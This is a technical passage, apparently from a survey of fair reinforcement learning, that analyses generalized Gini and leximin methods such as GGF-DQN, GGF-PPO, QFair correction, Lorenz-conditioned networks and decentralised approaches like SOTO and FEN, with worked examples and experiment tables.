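If ERAM's weights have an entropy bonus of strength τ and its policy has none, the best policy minimises e^(−V₁/τ) + … + e^(−Vₙ/τ). This is the exponential loss from the previous section with c = 1/τ, and its solution converges to leximin as τ approaches zero.

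The policy's entropy bonus can undo this. With a bonus of 0.01 on the policy and normalised returns, the solution for the service is x=0.44 for τ=1, but x=0.496 for τ=0.1. Lowering τ makes the exponential terms for A and B so small that the policy's bonus determines the choice between them. To approach leximin, the planner would have to reduce the policy's bonus much faster than τ. Park and colleagues' method has no bonus on the weights, so it doesn't approach leximin even in this limit.

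The regret bounds do not carry over directly to leximin, because regret is a difference between scores and leximin has no score. Mandal and Gan's bound does cover a GGF steep enough to have the same optimum as leximin, but it may be of little use. For example, under the very steep weights in the previous section, the scores of x=1/6 and the leximin optimum differed by only about 0.0000014. The bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so detecting this difference could take around 500 billion times as many episodes as detecting a difference of 1. In the service, the weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) lead to the same optimum with far fewer episodes.

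## Deep reinforcement learning with the generalized Gini function

The methods in the previous section search for the right weight on each beneficiary. A learning algorithm can also take the weights directly from the GGF by estimating each beneficiary's return during training and ranking the beneficiaries by estimated return. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in this way. These algorithms use neural networks instead of tables with an entry for every state and learn from experience without a model of the transitions.

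### Choosing actions by predicted returns

A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts, for each action in the current state, the return from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. In GGF-DQN, the prediction Q(s,a) is a vector with one return per beneficiary, and the agent takes the action whose vector has the highest GGF. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received the reward vector r and reached state s′. Training then moves Q(s,a) towards the target

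r + γ·Q′(s′,a\*), where a\* is the action a′ that maximises GGF( r + γ·Q′(s′,a′) ).

Q′ is an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally to make training more stable. The GGF only selects the next action, and the target is a sum of vectors. A network that predicted GGF scores directly could not learn this way, because the GGF is not additive.

Siddique and colleagues point out that this rule chooses a\* separately for each next state. GGF-DQN therefore optimises the expected GGF, which by Jensen's inequality is only a lower bound on the GGF of expected returns. Suppose the next state is one of two, with equal probability. In the first, the choice is between (10, 0) and (4, 4), and in the second, between (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights (2/3, 1/3), the unequal vectors have a GGF of 3.33 and (4, 4) has a GGF of 4, so GGF-DQN picks (4, 4) in both states. Picking (10, 0) in the first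 state and (0, 10) in the second would give expected returns of (5, 5), which have a GGF of 5.

GGF-DQN has no stable solution in the recurring example even though the transitions are deterministic, so Jensen's inequality doesn't account for every failure. With the steep weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and γ=0.9, always serving A gives returns of (60, 0, 10) before normalisation, which score 11.43. If the network has learned these returns, serving B once and then A for ever gives (54, 4, 10), which scores 12.86, so the agent switches to B. Always serving B gives (0, 40, 10), which scores 8.57. If the network then learns these returns, serving A once and then B for ever gives (6, 36, 10), which scores 11.43, so the agent switches back.

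The target rule is slightly more flexible than this because it includes r, so it can select a different next action after A than after B. But if the network learns the returns from any of the four possible combinations, the rule then selects a different combination. If the network has learned the returns from strict alternation, for example, the rule selects a second B after the first, because that scores 15.92 and returning to A scores 15.79. So no set of predictions can match its own targets. Once training stops, the network takes the same action in every period and scores at most 11.43, compared with 16 for the best mix.

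### Weighting gradients by rank

The other two algorithms adjust action probabilities directly, so they can learn to randomise. They use one network, the actor, to produce the probabilities and another, the critic, to estimate returns. Let Jᵢ be beneficiary i's expected return, and let ∇Jᵢ be its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the actor's parameters raises Jᵢ fastest. If r(i) is the current rank of beneficiary i, with rank 1 for the worst off, the gradient of the GGF is

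∇GGF(J) = w_r(1)·∇J₁ + w_r(2)·∇J₂ + … + w_r(n)·∇Jₙ.

At each update, the algorithm uses the critic to estimate each beneficiary's return from the starting states and ranks the beneficiaries by these estimates. It then sums the gradients of their returns, giving the largest weight to the worst off and progressively smaller weights to those better off, and moves the parameters in the direction of that sum. Because the ranking is based on returns over whole runs, the update targets the GGF of expected returns and avoids the ranking reversals that make dynamic programming fail.

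GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO differ in how they estimate the gradients. A2C (advantage actor-critic) makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted. PPO (proximal policy optimization) does the same but limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. With ten beneficiaries, either method needs a critic with ten outputs but only one actor.

In the service example, let x be the probability that the actor serves A. As x rises, the normalised returns of A, B and C change at the rates 6, −4 and 0. Between x=1/6 and x=0.4, A ranks second and B is best off, so the slope of the GGF is (2·6 − 1·4)/7 = 8/7. Between 0.4 and 0.75, A and B swap ranks and the slope is (1·6 − 2·4)/7 = −2/7. The gradient therefore jumps from positive to negative at the optimum without being zero. With a constant step size, the policy keeps crossing x=0.4, taking about four small steps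 down for every large step up. The average weights over time are 6/35 for A, 9/35 for B and 20/35 for C, the same as in the minimax exchange. Shrinking the step size over time makes the policy settle at the optimum.

Noise in the critic's estimates causes a different error. Suppose the estimated gap between A's and B's returns has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Slightly above x=0.4, the algorithm sometimes mistakenly ranks A below B and takes a large step up instead of a small step down. The two kinds of step balance when one ranking in five is wrong, which happens at about x=0.44. The policy therefore settles too high even if the estimation errors average zero, although the loss here is less than 1 per cent of the score.

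The GGF is concave in the occupancy measure but not in a network's parameters, so gradient steps may end at a local optimum. The theory of the earlier sections doesn't rule this out.

### The 2020 experiments

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on three simulated tasks.

| Task | Beneficiaries | What the agent chooses | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | 2: sea otters and the abalone they eat | One of five measures, such as introducing otters or preventing poaching | 50 |
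| Traffic lights | 4 roads at a junction | One of four light settings | 50 |
| Data centre | 16 computers sharing a network | The bandwidth of each computer | 20 |

The weights halved from each rank to the next. In the data centre, the worst-off computer therefore had about half the total weight, and the eight best-off together had about 0.4 per cent.

Siddique and colleagues scored a species-conservation policy by running it 50 times, averaging the return vectors and computing the GGF of the average. This measures the welfare of expected returns, which is not quite what GGF-DQN optimises.

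In all three tasks, each GGF algorithm tested scored higher than its standard version. The returns were also less unequal, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). GGF-DQN did well on the species task, but GGF-PPO scored best on the traffic task. Siddique and colleagues suggest that the traffic task, which is harder, may require a stochastic policy, partly because the agent can't observe everything that matters. They did not run GGF-DQN on the data centre task, whose actions are continuous. The GGF versions still scored higher when the weights in the species task fell tenfold from rank to rank, and GGF-PPO outscored PPO when the traffic changed over the day.

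The average return fell, as expected, but Siddique and colleagues describe the loss as limited. In 2019, Weng reported that an earlier version of GGF-DQN had an average wait of 427.05 time steps at a simulated junction, 1.5 per cent longer than the 420.72 for standard DQN. The waits were much more equal across lanes, though.

### From discounted to average rewards

A traffic controller runs indefinitely, so long-run averages may be a better measure of how it treats each road than discounted returns. The algorithms above use discounting, however, because it makes learning easier. Siddique and colleagues therefore bound how much a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards can lose on long-run averages:

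GGF(averages of the discounted optimum) ≥ GGF(averages of the average optimum) − R·(1−γ)·(ρ₁ + ρ₂), with ρ = σ/(γ − (1−γ)·σ).

R measures the size of the rewards. Each of the two policies has its own ρ. σ is meant to measure how long the policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. For σ=10, the possible loss is about 0.22·R with γ=0.99 and about 0.02·R with γ=0.999.

The proof shows that each policy's normalised discounted returns differ from its long-run averages by at most R·(1−γ)·ρ. The discounted-optimal policy scores at least as high as the average-optimal policy on discounted returns, so its score on long-run averages can be lower by at most the sum of the two policies' differences.

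The definition of σ contains a mistake. Each policy has a matrix H that records how much the expected visits to each state, added up over time, deviate from their long-run share. Siddique and colleagues define σ as the spectral radius of H, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. But their proof requires the spectral norm, the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector, which can be much larger than the spectral radius.

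As a result, the stated bound can fail even with one beneficiary. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per period, or travel for 70 periods without reward to a place where the reward is 1 per period. It can also travel back. With γ=0.99, the discounted value of staying is 50 and that of travelling is about 49.5, so the discounted-optimal policy is to stay, which loses 0.5 per period in the long run. Both spectral radii equal 1, and the stated bound allows a loss of only about 0.03. The proof works if the spectral norm replaces the spectral radius, but in this example the bound then applies only when γ is above about 0.997.

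The general conclusion still holds, because the possible loss shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In the traffic task, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 hardly changed GGF-PPO's scores, so 0.99 was probably high enough for that task.

### One network for many weightings

These algorithms need a new training run whenever the planner changes the weights. In their June 2026 paper on sets of fair policies, Siddique and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the network the weights as an extra input. They build on the Envelope algorithm, which does this for ordinary weighted sums. During training, the algorithm pairs randomly drawn weights with recorded steps, so the network can learn about many weightings from each step. After training, the planner enters the chosen weights, and the network predicts a return vector for each action.

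The paper presents three versions of its algorithm. F-MDQ, the stationary version, replaces Envelope's weighted sum with the GGF and otherwise works like GGF-DQN. FN-MDQ also gives the network each beneficiary's accrued rewards, so that the agent can help whoever has fallen behind. FNS-MDQ also lets the agent randomize its actions.

The published update rules for FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ do not quite do what the paper intends. FN-MDQ's rule selects the next action by the GGF of future returns alone. The network takes the accrued rewards as input, but the rule does not add them to the returns before scoring. In the paper's example discussed earlier, where two users have accrued (10, 0), the future returns (0, 10) and (5, 5) score 2 and 5. The rule therefore selects (5, 5), although (0, 10) gives fairer totals. Adding the accrued rewards before scoring would fix this, and the code used in the experiments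 may do so.

The printed rule for FNS-MDQ averages the GGF scores of the individual actions, weighted by their probabilities. This average can't exceed the score of the best single action, so mixing actions brings no benefit under the rule. In the service, the mix x=0.4 would score 0.97, below the 1.14 for always serving A, although the GGF score of the mix's expected returns is 1.6. For mixing to score higher, the rule would have to average the return vectors before applying the GGF.

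Siddique and colleagues compared the three versions with Envelope and two other methods that learn many policies at once, GPI-LS and Pareto conditioned networks (PCN). They trained each method five times on the species task, on a grid where an agent gathers three kinds of resources, and on an online shop that advertises seven products. Their methods had the highest GGF scores on all three tasks. On the resource task, FNS-MDQ had more unequal returns than the other two versions but a higher GGF score, because it collected more in total.

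They also report the hypervolume, which is the volume of the region of return vectors that the learned policies dominate. It measures how good and how varied the policies are, but not how fair.

| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 | 11.69 | 10.17 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
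| FN-MDQ | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

F-MDQ has a slightly lower hypervolume than Envelope on every task, so replacing the weighted sum with the GGF did not widen the range of policies. FNS-MDQ's advantage is clear on the resource task, but on the advertising task the differences between methods are much smaller than its standard deviation of 2.45.

Siddique and colleagues tested whether the network generalises by entering the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) on the species task. FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ gave the most balanced populations, and Envelope's were unbalanced. But the GGF always gives the larger weight to the worse-off species, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) define the same GGF, and (0.5, 0.5) gives the plain average. The test therefore covers only one setting in which the GGF favours the worse-off species.

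### Correcting a finished policy

In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues proposed a method for making an existing policy fairer without retraining it. The base policy comes from ordinary training on the sum of all rewards. The agent then runs this policy, choosing a random action 10 per cent of the time, and records each beneficiary's rewards. From these records, a second network called QFair learns how much each action will raise the GGF of the final totals, given the state s and the accrued rewards R. When the agent acts, it combines the base policy π with QFair's score Q:

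π′(a|s,R) is proportional to π(a|s)·exp( λ·Q(s,R,a) ).

A larger λ moves the policy further towards fairness, and λ=0 leaves it unchanged. Siddique and colleagues derive the formula by maximising an estimate of the welfare gain while limiting how far the new policy departs from the old one. QFair's predictions assume that the agent goes back to the recorded behaviour after the next action. The formula therefore improves the base policy by one step and doesn't generally lead to the fairest policy.

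An action that the base policy never takes also has probability zero in the corrected policy. In the service, the policy with the largest sum always serves A. If it gives "serve B" a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero for every λ. Siddique and colleagues rescale Q at every step to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the actions. With two actions, the scores are then always 1 and −1 unless they tie, regardless of how much the choice affects fairness. If the base policy gives "serve B" a probability of 0.01, the correction makes it the more likely action only if QFair favours B and λ is fairly large, above about 2.3.

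Siddique and colleagues still had to train QFair for 500,000 steps, compared with a million for each base policy. Changing the GGF weights changes the welfare gains that QFair must predict, so QFair needs retraining, although the planner can reuse the recorded rewards.

They compared the corrected policies with the base policies and with agents trained on the GGF from the start. On the species task, the corrected policies produced the most equal populations and protected the smaller population best. The table shows the results for another task, a maze of four rooms with three kinds of resources, one of which gives a reward only some of the time. Siddique and colleagues report the total, smallest and largest returns. Subtracting the smallest and largest from the total gives the middle return, and the last column shows the GGF of all three returns with the steep weights.

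| Agent | Total | Smallest return | Largest return | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290.0 | 0.03 | 262.6 | 45.3 |
| Corrected PPO | 296.5 | 0.22 | 208.1 | 55.0 |
| GGF-PPO | 280.1 | 57.05 | 146.0 | 75.5 |
| A2C | 281.2 | 0.18 | 200.5 | 51.8 |
| Corrected A2C | 269.2 | 0.33 | 169.9 | 52.7 |
| GGF-A2C | 257.2 | 2.79 | 146.7 | 53.3 |
| DQN | 286.4 | 0.31 | 231.2 | 48.9 |
| Corrected DQN | 287.4 | 0.25 | 184.1 | 55.9 |
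| GGF-DQN | 285.8 | 0.24 | 213.9 | 51.2 |

The correction raised the GGF of all three base policies, and corrected DQN scored higher than GGF-DQN. But almost all of the gain came from shifting returns from the best-off resource to the middle one. The worst-off resource still got less than 1 out of nearly 300, and only GGF-PPO raised its return substantially.

The results were similar on a task with four crops that regrow at different speeds. GGF-PPO's smallest return was 52.1 and its total was 483. Corrected PPO had a total of 804 but a smallest return of 0.03. Uncorrected PPO was trained to maximize the total but reached only 700. The base policies were therefore not optimal even for their own objective, though part of the gap may come from the discount factor of 0.95 used in training.

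The GGF-trained agents may also have been at a disadvantage, because Siddique and colleagues tuned the settings of the base policies but reused the 2020 paper's settings for the GGF agents. That paper did not include the maze or the crops.

### Preferential treatment and Lorenz-conditioned networks

All the methods so far are meant to treat beneficiaries impartially. The June 2026 paper mentions methods by Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) and by Qian and colleagues (2025) that favour certain users and treat everyone else equally. The planner has to decide in advance how much to favour each user. For a known model, the weighted OWA from the section on linear programs can express a similar preference.

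A planner who doesn't want to choose any weights can train a network to produce many Lorenz-optimal policies. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) does this with Lorenz-conditioned networks. The network takes the state, a desired return vector and the number of steps in which to achieve it, and outputs a probability for each action. The agent stores past episodes with their returns, and the network learns by imitation to repeat the actions that led to those returns. To find better policies, the agent picks a stored return vector that no other stored vector Lorenz-dominates, raises it slightly and uses the result as the network's desired return.

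The store has limited space, so the agent discards episodes that are far from the Lorenz-optimal ones or too similar to others. Michailidis and colleagues note that very unequal vectors can be Lorenz-optimal. For example, (3, 4) doesn't Lorenz-dominate (8, 0), because its total is smaller. In one variant, the agent therefore divides the largest episode total equally, uses the result as a reference point and keeps the episodes closest to it. If (8, 0) has the largest total, the reference point is (4, 4), whether or not any policy can achieve it.

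A parameter λ between 0 and 1 relaxes the fairness requirement. The planner compares vectors equal to λ times the sorted returns plus 1−λ times the Lorenz vector. For two beneficiaries, the components of this vector are the smaller return and the larger return plus 1−λ times the smaller. Setting λ=0 gives Lorenz dominance, and only then is a transfer from the better off to the worse off guaranteed to count as an improvement. For example, (5, 3) dominates (8, 0) when λ=0, but not when λ is above 0, because 5+3·(1−λ) is then less than 8. The vector (6, 3), which has a higher total, dominates (8, 0) as long as λ is at most 1/3.

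Michailidis and colleagues tested the networks on planning a new public transport line in Xi'an, on a grid of 841 cells, and in Amsterdam, on a grid of 1,645 cells. They divided the cells into two to ten groups by house price and treated each group as a beneficiary whose reward was the share of its travel demand that the line served. They report that their method outperformed PCN and GPI-LS, especially with many groups. One of their measures, the total return times one minus the Gini index, is the GGF with the classic Gini weights on a different scale.

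Imitation suits these planning tasks because they are deterministic. In a stochastic task, the agent may store an episode that went well by chance, and the network will then learn to copy actions that usually give a lower return.

### How close the networks come to the optimum

Most of these experiments compare a network trained for fairness with one trained for something else. A higher GGF score then shows that the training had an effect, but not how much better a policy could be. In the maze, corrected PPO scored 55.0 and PPO scored 45.3, but GGF-PPO scored 75.5, so the optimum is at least 20 points above corrected PPO's score.

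A policy's GGF score cannot exceed its average return per resource, so the largest achievable average is an upper limit on the optimal GGF score. The largest total observed in the maze was 296.5, an average of 98.8 per resource. If no policy can collect much more than that, the optimum lies between 75.5 and about 99, and GGF-PPO reaches at least three quarters of it. This is only an estimate, because nobody has computed the largest possible total.

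*LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that learns a set of policies from the preferences of several teachers, and reports the GGF of the best run from the set. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to exceed the expected score of the policy that produced it, and a larger set of policies makes this more likely. The paper notes that the method aims to find the possible trade-offs, not to decide which of them is fair.

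Tu and colleagues compared deep networks with exact optima. They again used machine replacement, with two to five identical machines, few enough to solve exactly with a linear program. Their network takes as input only the number of machines in each condition. They trained one version for each number of machines and another for all numbers together. The ordinary network in the table takes each machine's condition as a separate input and maximises the sum.

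| Machines | Replacement costs | Exact optimum | Count-based network | Count-based, trained on all sizes | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exponential | 14.19 | 14.12 | 14.11 | 13.56 |
| 5 | Exponential | 13.77 | 12.96 | 13.28 | 12.83 |
| 2 | Quadratic | 16.17 | 16.14 | 16.14 | 15.36 |
| 5 | Quadratic | 15.91 | 15.87 | 15.86 | 14.73 |

The gap between the count-based network and the optimum ranges from 0.2 to 5.9 per cent. With five machines and exponential costs, the count-based network beat the ordinary network by only 1 per cent, and it took the exact optimum to show that it could still improve by nearly 6 per cent.

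These optima, which Tu and colleagues computed for the GGF, are also leximin-optimal. Because the machines are identical, treating them symmetrically gives each one the highest achievable average return. The smallest return cannot exceed the average, so leximin selects the same return vector. This makes the task an easy test of fairness, because the network only has to maximise the average while treating the machines symmetrically, and never has to reduce the total return to help the worst-off machine.

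None of the experiments described here compares a deep method with the exact leximin optimum when the beneficiaries differ. Byeon and colleagues came closest, comparing their ERAM algorithm with exact maximin values on small random processes, but maximin covers only the smallest return. The linear programs for leximin would provide this benchmark for small processes. Comparing the sorted returns one by one would be best, because a single score can change little when one of the returns changes a lot. In the service, moving from x=0.4 to x=0.5 lowers the steep GGF score by less than 2 per cent, from 1.60 to 1.57, but lowers the second-smallest return by 17 per cent, from 2.4 to 2.

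## Fair policies when each agent acts on its own

In the previous sections, a single controller sees the whole state and chooses every action. Traffic junctions or warehouse robots may instead have to choose their own actions from local information. Each also receives its own reward, so the beneficiaries are also the actors. Even if they all follow the policy that is best for the group, they cannot coordinate their choices as one controller would.

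### Two agents and one channel

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a channel that carries one message per period. In each period, each agent either sends or waits. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it sends while the other waits. If both send, the messages collide and neither gets a reward. An agent's return is its long-run average reward per period.

A central controller can toss a coin in every period and let the winner send, so each agent sends half the time and gets 0.5. If each agent instead tosses its own coin to decide whether to send, A gets a message through only when A sends and B waits, which happens in a quarter of the periods. In half of the periods they collide or both wait, so each agent gets only 0.25.

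When the agents randomize independently, no other pair of sending probabilities gives the worse-off agent a higher return. If A sends with probability p and B with probability q, their returns are p(1−q) and q(1−p). Their product is p(1−p)·q(1−q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller return is at most 1/4.

A shared clock removes the loss, because A can send in odd periods and B in even ones. Agents without a clock who can observe collisions can each toss a coin every period until a message gets through, which takes two periods on average, and then take turns. Memory therefore raises the welfare of expected returns here, although it cannot do so for a central controller who may randomise. The stationary policy that matches turn-taking is the joint coin toss, which separate agents cannot carry out.

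Zhang and Shah give general bounds on this loss. They take an optimal central policy and let each agent keep only the probabilities of its own actions in each state, which discards any correlation between the agents. The best decentralised policy scores at least as high as the resulting policy and no higher than the central one. In the channel, these bounds are 0.25 and 0.5. Agents with a clock can reach the upper bound, but agents without a clock or memory can reach only the lower one.

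If the central policy is deterministic, no correlation between the agents' actions is lost when they act separately, so the bounds coincide. A planner can therefore add the time step to the state and look for a deterministic optimum such as taking turns. The solver may still return the coin toss, which is just as good for a central controller. Each agent also has to see the whole state, since its action probabilities depend on it.

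In the channel, a joint draw gives each agent less than 2.72 times what separate coin flips give, however many agents there are. With ten agents, the joint draw gives each of them 0.1, while separate coins that come up "send" a tenth of the time give each about 0.039.

More seriously, the achievable set is no longer convex. With separate coins, the agents can achieve (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their average. The minimax exchange then fails, because the best weighted return is at least 0.5 for any weights, while the highest achievable minimum return is 0.25. Maximizing a GGF can also select a much less equal policy than it would for a central controller. With weights (2/3, 1/3), two fair coins score 0.25, but letting A always send scores 0.33, the highest score possible with separate coins. That policy gives B nothing, while the central optimum gives each agent 0.5.

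### Two networks for each agent

In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) train separate agents to maximise a welfare function of everyone's expected returns. The function can be a GGF or an α-fair sum, which adds up a concave function of each return. An agent can be responsible for several beneficiaries, such as the two roads at a junction, but in most of the experiments each agent has only one.

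As with a single controller, the gradient of the GGF is the sum of the beneficiaries' gradients, weighted by rank. Agent i therefore has to know how its actions affect everyone's return. A central critic could estimate this from the full state, but Zimmer and colleagues do without one. Each agent has a local critic that predicts its own future return V̂ᵢ from its observation oᵢ. After each action, the agent calculates its advantage, the amount by which things went better than predicted:

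Âᵢ = rᵢ + γ·V̂ᵢ(oᵢ′) − V̂ᵢ(oᵢ)

where oᵢ′ is the next observation. The agents then send each other their advantages and estimated returns. Each agent ranks the returns and calculates

Â = w_r(1)·Â₁ + w_r(2)·Â₂ + … + w_r(n)·Âₙ

where r(i) is the rank of agent i. If Â is positive, the agent makes its recent action more likely, and otherwise less likely. No centre has to set the weights, because every agent can sort the same list, and the agents never exchange observations or actions.

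Suppose both agents in the channel send half the time and B is slightly worse off. With weights (2/3, 1/3), a period in which A waits and B sends has Â = 2/3·0.75 − 1/3·0.25, or about 0.42. A period in which A sends and B waits has an Â of about 0.08. A therefore learns to wait more often.

The sum Â also includes the effects of other agents' good and bad luck, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent's own action caused a good result. Training on Â may even make an agent unlearn how to earn rewards for itself. Zimmer and colleagues therefore give each agent two policy networks, a design they call SOTO ("self-oriented team-oriented"). The self-oriented network learns only from the agent's own advantage. The team-oriented network learns from Â and takes as inputs the agent's observation, its neighbours' estimated returns and the action probabilities that the self-oriented network proposes.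 When an agent is worse off than its neighbours, its team-oriented network can copy those probabilities.

At the start of training, the agent always acts on the self-oriented network. The probability of using this network falls steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. From then on, the agent uses and trains only the team-oriented network.

Zimmer and colleagues test two levels of communication during training. In one, every agent sends its advantages to all the others. In the fully decentralised version, agents exchange advantages only with neighbours and treat the ones they don't receive as zero. After training, agents in both versions send only their estimated returns, and only to neighbours.

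Zimmer and colleagues also prove that the welfare converges to within some distance of the optimum. The proof assumes that every return is concave in the policies' parameters, which Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) call idealised in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The assumption fails even in the channel, where A's return p(1−q) is 1 at (p, q) = (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), but only 0.25 halfway between. A concave function would be at least 0.5 at that midpoint. Under maximin, agents can get stuck at (1, 0), where the smallest return is 0 and neither agent can raise it by changing its policy alone. For returns that are only locally concave, Zimmer and colleagues prove convergence to the neighbourhood of a local optimum.

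The distance in the theorem includes the error from ignoring how one agent's actions affect the others. Zimmer and colleagues concede that this error is not negligible when agents depend on each other. In the channel, agents who ignored the effect would both learn to send all the time and get nothing. But the rewards in the advantages already reflect every agent's actions, so the algorithm probably captures more of this effect than the theorem accounts for.

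### Equalising returns instead of maximising welfare

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, measure fairness by the coefficient of variation. Their method, FEN (Fair-Efficient Network), gives each agent the reward

(ū/c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average over all agents, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one period, and ε is 0.1. The numerator rises with the group's average. The denominator penalises an agent for being above the average as well as for being below it.

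A controller inside each agent picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 periods. One maximises the agent's own reward. The other three learn to act randomly, but in ways the controller can distinguish, which gives it different ways to leave resources to others. After training, the controller chose the selfish sub-policy more often when the agent was below average. Agents estimate ū without a central coordinator by using a gossip algorithm, in which each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours.

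This reward can favour wasteful policies. Suppose the service in the recurring example could also idle, which rewards only C. It could then produce returns of (1, 1, 1) as well as the leximin optimum, (2.4, 2.4, 1). Every agent's FEN reward is 10/c under equal returns, but under the leximin optimum it is about 5.7/c for A and B and 3.3/c for C. All three agents would therefore favour (1, 1, 1), even though (2.4, 2.4, 1) Pareto-dominates it. Minimising the Gini index would lead to the same choice. Jiang and Lu prove that FEN's optimum is Pareto-efficient, but they assume that the agents can divide any unused resources in any proportions, which C's fixed reward rules out here.

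### How the two methods compare

Both papers use a small scheduling task in which four agents move on a grid with a single resource. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each period in which it occupies the resource, so perfect sharing would give each agent an average of 0.25 per period. In the table, a smaller coefficient of variation (CV) means more equal returns.

| Tested by | Method | Time in use | CV | Smallest return | Largest return |
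|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Lu | Selfish agents | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Jiang and Lu | Smallest return as shared reward | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Jiang and Lu | FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | FEN, without gossip | 93% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | GGF, one network | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | GGF, SOTO | 91% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
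| Zimmer and colleagues | α-fair, SOTO | 94% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | FEN, with gossip | 72% | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | GGF, SOTO, neighbours only | 87% | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

When all agents can exchange advantages, the worst-off agent gets 80 per cent of a perfect share with the GGF. The second network does not improve results on this task. SOTO's lead over FEN is also small when compared with the FEN scores that Jiang and Lu reported.

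When agents can communicate only with neighbours, which on this task are at most one cell away, SOTO's smallest return drops from 0.20 to 0.02. An agent on the resource may never hear from an agent across the grid who gets nothing, and in that case it can't give weight to that agent's return.

The second network matters more on a harder task, in which ten agents chase targets and become larger and faster with each catch. Zimmer and colleagues report that SOTO achieved a higher total return and a higher smallest return on this task than both the single network and FEN, even when agents communicated only with neighbours. Replacing the trained self-oriented network with a random one removed much of the benefit. Training a single network on one goal and then the other also failed, because the network lost the ability to catch targets once training shifted to the team goal.

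The chase also shows how hard it is to train agents directly on the smallest return. In Jiang and Lu's version, agents trained on this shared reward caught 18 targets in total, while FEN agents caught 830 and selfish agents 791. Early on, the worst-off agent almost always catches nothing, so the shared reward stays near zero whatever the others do, and the agents have little to learn from.

A central policy trained on the smallest return did even worse on the scheduling task, keeping the resource in use only 12 per cent of the time. A central policy can do anything that separate agents can, so its optimum is at least as good as theirs. The low score shows how hard the policy was to learn, since four agents with five moves each have 625 joint actions. Zimmer and colleagues had more success with separate policies and a central critic, which gave the most equal returns on the scheduling task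 but did poorly on the chase.

On a simulated grid of nine junctions, each with its own controller, SOTO had the lowest waiting times and FEN had the longest total wait. Zimmer and colleagues suspect a vicious circle: several agents choose a bad sub-policy at once, the average falls, and the remaining agents, now above average, choose bad sub-policies too to avoid the penalty. On a data-centre task with 16 computers, SOTO's bandwidths were more equal than FEN's. Giving every computer a fixed bandwidth produced the most equal bandwidths, but a lower total than SOTO.

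FEN's penalty for being above average also causes problems when agents have unequal opportunities. In a variant of the chase, only two agents could collect one of the three resources. Under FEN, these two collected no more than the others, although no other agent could use what they left behind. Under the α-fair version of SOTO, they collected much more of that resource.

Xu and colleagues maximise an α-fair sum in two games about a common resource, and report higher totals and fairer outcomes than the same kind of algorithm trained to maximise the total. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) instead constrains workloads by requiring Jain's index to stay above a threshold. The index is 1 when workloads are equal and 1/n when one of n agents does everything. In a simulated resuscitation with three agents, ordinary training gave an index of 0.33, so one agent did practically all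 the work. A threshold of 0.85 raised the index to 0.93, and the success rate was 86 per cent, compared with 83 per cent under ordinary training. With a threshold of 0.75, however, the average index was only 0.67, even though Ekpo and colleagues report that the policy almost always satisfied the constraint.

Averages like these can hide unfair episodes. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes in which a trained team divides its rewards very unequally. It found about three times as many as the best existing search method with the same number of runs. Wang and Xie argue that fair training cannot rule out such episodes in states that the agents never visited during training. The teams they tested had learned to maximise their total reward, so it is unclear how many unfair episodes a GGF-trained team would have.

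### Leximin over joint actions

Matsui has applied leximin itself to several agents. *A Study Toward Multi-Objective Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Considering Worst Case and Fairness* (Matsui, 2023) describes an earlier method in which a central learner treats each agent's result as a separate objective. For every state and joint action, the learner stores a vector of predicted returns, one per agent, and it ranks the joint actions by applying leximin to these vectors. If the vectors contain costs, the comparison starts from the largest entry instead of the smallest.

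Matsui (2022), in *A Study for Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Among Agents*, points out that the central table is large because it covers all the agents' states and actions jointly. The 2023 paper therefore uses agents that each have their own table and learn while acting. These agents still need to exchange values, because sorting a vector requires all of its components.

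Applying leximin at each step ignores past rewards, so it leads to the ranking reversals described earlier. In the channel, the learner also never settles on a policy, even if it controls both agents, much like GGF-DQN in the service example. Suppose γ=0.9 and the table holds the values for A always sending after the current step. Before normalisation, letting A send now has a value of (10, 0) and letting B send now has a value of (9, 1), so leximin selects B. If the table instead holds the values for B always sending, leximin selects A.

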